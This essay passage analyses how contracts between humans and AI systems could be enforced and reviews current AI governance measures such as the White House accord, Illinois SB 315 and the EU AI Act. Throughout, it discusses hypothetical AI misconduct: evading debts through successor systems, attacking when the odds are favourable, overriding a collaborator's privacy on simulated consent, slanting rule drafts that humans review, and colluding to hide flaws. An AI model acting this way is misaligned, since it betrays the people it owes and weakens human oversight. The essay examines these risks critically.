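Suppose an AI system owes a customer work worth 100. It builds a successor for 20, transfers everything it owns to the successor and deletes itself. If the debt disappears with the old system, any system that owes more than 20 has a reason to do this. In company law, a company formed by a merger normally takes on its predecessors' debts. Similarly, an AI system that receives another system's weights, money or computing power could take on that system's obligations, and a court could hold the original deposit until the successor fulfils them. A government's or company's promise to an AI system should also bind the next government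 or the company's new owner.

A successor may be legally bound by a promise and still find it profitable to break it. In the earlier trading example with a discount factor of 0.999, all future trade is worth 3,000 and a successful attack is worth 5,000. A system with a 40 percent chance of winning would not attack, because the expected value of attacking is only 2,000. A successor with the same goals and patience but a 70 percent chance would attack, because the expected value rises to 3,500. The other parties therefore need to know how much more powerful a successor is, as well as whether it has inherited its predecessor's goals.

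Tests of both versions and proofs about their software would help, though they have the same limits as any check for deception. Small risks also add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite has a 99 percent chance of preserving a commitment, the commitment has about a 61 percent chance of surviving 50 rewrites.

Omohundro's slides also propose hardware "provably isolated from its software". A limit built into such hardware would survive any change to the program, but would no longer apply if the program moved to a different machine. The parties would be prudent to give a successor its predecessor's powers gradually and to store the old version in case they need to go back to it.

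### Approximating an agreement

People cannot negotiate over every decision an AI agent makes. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents instead approximate what the affected parties would agree to. Contractualism is the view that people with different values can find the right rules by asking what they would all accept under fair conditions. A resource-rational agent puts more effort into the answer when the extra accuracy justifies the effort.

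One way to score an arrangement x is to multiply the gains of all N parties:

Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δu_N(x)

Here Δuᵢ(x) is how much party i gains from the arrangement compared with not cooperating. If two parties each gain 4, the score is 16. If one gains 9 and the other 1, the score is only 9, although the total gain is larger. An arrangement that gives one party no gain scores zero.

Finding the best arrangement takes time and computing power, so the agent subtracts a penalty for these from each method's expected score and picks the method with the highest result. Suppose a ready-made rule has an expected score of 12 and a penalty of 1, while a simulated negotiation has an expected score of 16. The simulation is worth running if its penalty is less than 5. Other methods include bringing real people together to negotiate and asking what would happen if everybody acted the same way.

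Levine and colleagues tested the idea on 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In one, the agent must decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator nobody can reach. Following the usual rule was the best answer in the easy cases, but in the hard ones everyone would benefit if the agent broke it.

The researchers prompted four models to follow rules, simulate a negotiation, choose between these two methods, or simply answer. Rule-following used few words and worked well on the easy cases but poorly on the hard ones. Simulated negotiation was nearly always right but used the most words. Letting the model choose was a compromise between accuracy and length, and helped the smallest model most.

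These results show that a prompt can change how much effort a model puts into a decision. They are weaker evidence that the decisions are good, because the researchers wrote the cases and set the correct answers by asking what a negotiation would produce. Models told to simulate a negotiation would be expected to score well on that test.

The approach could help a contract adapt. Levine and colleagues describe a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. If all the neighbours agree to a late New Year's party, an agent that understands the purpose of the ban could allow an exception. The agent could also work out a new rule when circumstances change, with or without asking the people affected.

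An agent that only imagines people's consent can easily get it wrong. If it opens the collaborator's file and he would have objected, it has violated his privacy, even if it simulated his response carefully. An agent with an interest in the result may also be too quick to conclude that he would have agreed. It would be safer to let agents propose exceptions and leave the decision to the people affected, unless waiting would cause serious harm and the agent can undo what it does.

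The formula also does little for a weak party. To take an example that is not in the paper, suppose humans and AI systems are dividing 10 units. If each side would get nothing without a deal, the score is highest when each gets 5. If the AI systems could take 6 without a deal and humans would get nothing, the score is highest when humans get 2 and the AI systems get 8. The calculation would protect humans only if it started from a position where their rights were already secure, and the formula cannot supply those rights.

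### Trusting the AI systems that write the rules

Levine and colleagues suggest that AI systems could each represent a different group in a debate and submit the resulting bargain to a human committee. Developers could then train other models on the bargains the committee accepts.

The committee's control may be weaker than it looks. If it reads 40 pages an hour, a 2,000-page draft takes 50 hours, and the AI systems could write several more drafts in that time. They would also choose what to put in the summary, and Rehm's experiment showed how much that can affect a vote. A law that serves AI systems could define "serious harm" just narrowly enough to exclude what they usually do. To repeal a rule that developers have trained into a model's weights, people have to retrain the model and check that its behaviour has changed, rather than just delete a sentence.

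An AI system's approval of a rule is also poor evidence that the rule is fair. Anthropic asks its Claude models for comments on the constitution it trains them to follow. It acknowledges in the document that training shapes Claude's endorsement, so it does not treat that endorsement as strong evidence that the document is right.

In his 2009 roadmap, Omohundro wrote that AI systems will have to design the technology for the contract, and added, "But we must trust the design AIs!" People therefore need safe AI systems to build the contract that is supposed to make powerful AI systems safe to live with.

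Machine-checked proofs offer a partial solution. Omohundro wanted designers to start with the properties a society needs and then generate the "provably least restrictive constraints" that secure them. Even an untrusted AI system could generate these constraints if it also supplied a proof. For rules that nobody can state formally, people could ask systems from different developers to look for flaws in one another's drafts, though this helps only if the systems don't share an interest in hiding the flaws.

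### How today's agreements compare

No government or company has adopted a contract of the kind Omohundro described, but several current agreements and laws cover parts of it.

| Agreement | Who enforces it, and against whom | Collusion among AI systems | Human rights | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Each company checks itself | Not listed | Not listed | The signatories |
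| Illinois SB 315 | The state's attorney general, against developers | Covered only if it leads to a serious incident | Life and property in a catastrophe | The state legislature, unless Congress overrides it |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission and national authorities, against developers and organisations that use AI | A voluntary code lists it as a risk to consider | Bans some practices and requires some assessments | EU legislators, with some details left to the Commission |
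| Council of Europe convention | Governments, against public bodies and companies | No specific rule | Its main purpose | All member states of the treaty together |
| Developers' constitutions | The developer, by training its own models | Anthropic's forbids some forms of it | Varies | The developer |
| Technical standards for agents | Software rejects invalid messages | No rule, and easier contact between agents | No rule | The groups that maintain them |

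President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes its four layers. Each company monitors its models, has an internal team check the monitoring, hires an outside auditor or evaluator, and has an independent board committee oversee the work. The monitoring should cover hacking, biological threats and chemical threats.

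The companies have since agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single method of testing (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so two auditors could judge the same conduct differently. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes of a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the AI auditors. Her company sells such audits, so she has an interest in the answer.

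The accord falls short of Omohundro's first requirement because no signatory can penalise another, though other parties might penalise them. Arnold & Porter expect that customers could write the commitments into their contracts and that insurers could take them into account. Regulators could also sue a company for deceiving the public if it broke its promise. The signatories will meet regularly to set standards, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. These meetings could help them agree on what counts as a breach, but competition authorities should watch them because they bring rivals together.

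The US government has stronger tools outside the accord. Fortune (2026) reports that the government effectively took two Anthropic models off the market in June through export controls. In August the government decided not to publish its framework for testing new models. Keeping the rules secret prevents other parties from noticing a breach and acting on it.

Illinois's SB 315 has an outside enforcer and published rules. From 2028, developers with revenue above $500 million that build the most advanced models must have an independent auditor check their compliance each year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with earlier laws that rely on developers' own reports. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result.

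The penalties are small for such companies. Latham & Watkins puts the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can sue, so people who are harmed cannot claim damages under the Act. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might not be reportable, because loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and deception counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

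In CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*, computer scientist Bamshad Mobasher says such laws also need to protect people from surveillance, discrimination and leaks of private data. Industry representative Megan Stokes worries that audits nobody has tried before will give the public false confidence.

Congress may limit what the states can do next. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the proposed FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, now wants a federal minimum that would leave more protective state laws in place. Such a minimum would be a useful meta-constraint because states could strengthen the protection but not weaken it, though somebody would have to decide which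 laws are more protective. A Utah legislator objected to blocking state laws for three years, calling that "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

The EU AI Act has much larger penalties. Developers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3 percent of worldwide annual sales, or 15 million euros if that is more. A company with sales of 20 billion euros could owe 600 million. The Act bans some harmful manipulation and social scoring, and will require some organisations to assess how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights. Many duties for high-risk systems have yet to take effect.

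The Act also contains a meta-constraint. The Commission can take a type of system off the high-risk list only if doing so does not lower the overall protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. EU legislators could still remove that condition by amending the Act.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, deals most directly with human rights. Governments that join must ensure that public bodies respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. They have more freedom in how they address risks from private companies, and they can exempt national security. The treaty has no court of its own. It is hard to weaken by amendment because every government that has joined must consent, but any of them can easily leave by giving about three months' notice.

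Developers' constitutions apply to the models themselves. Levine and colleagues describe a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and the developer trains it on the results. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not help other AI systems, including its own copies, to act unsafely. Training on a document should influence a model more than the written ban in the market experiment did, but Anthropic's models still attacked real organisations in 2026. No outside party can enforce the constitution or stop Anthropic from changing it.

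Technical standards can apply to agents with many owners. Ruan and Zhang point out that one owner cannot control another's agent by writing instructions for it. They mention two early standards, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, and Google's A2A, which lets agents communicate with each other. Neither sets rules for what an agent may do to a third party. Future versions could require signed identities, tamper-evident records and a human contact to whom an agent can report a breach.
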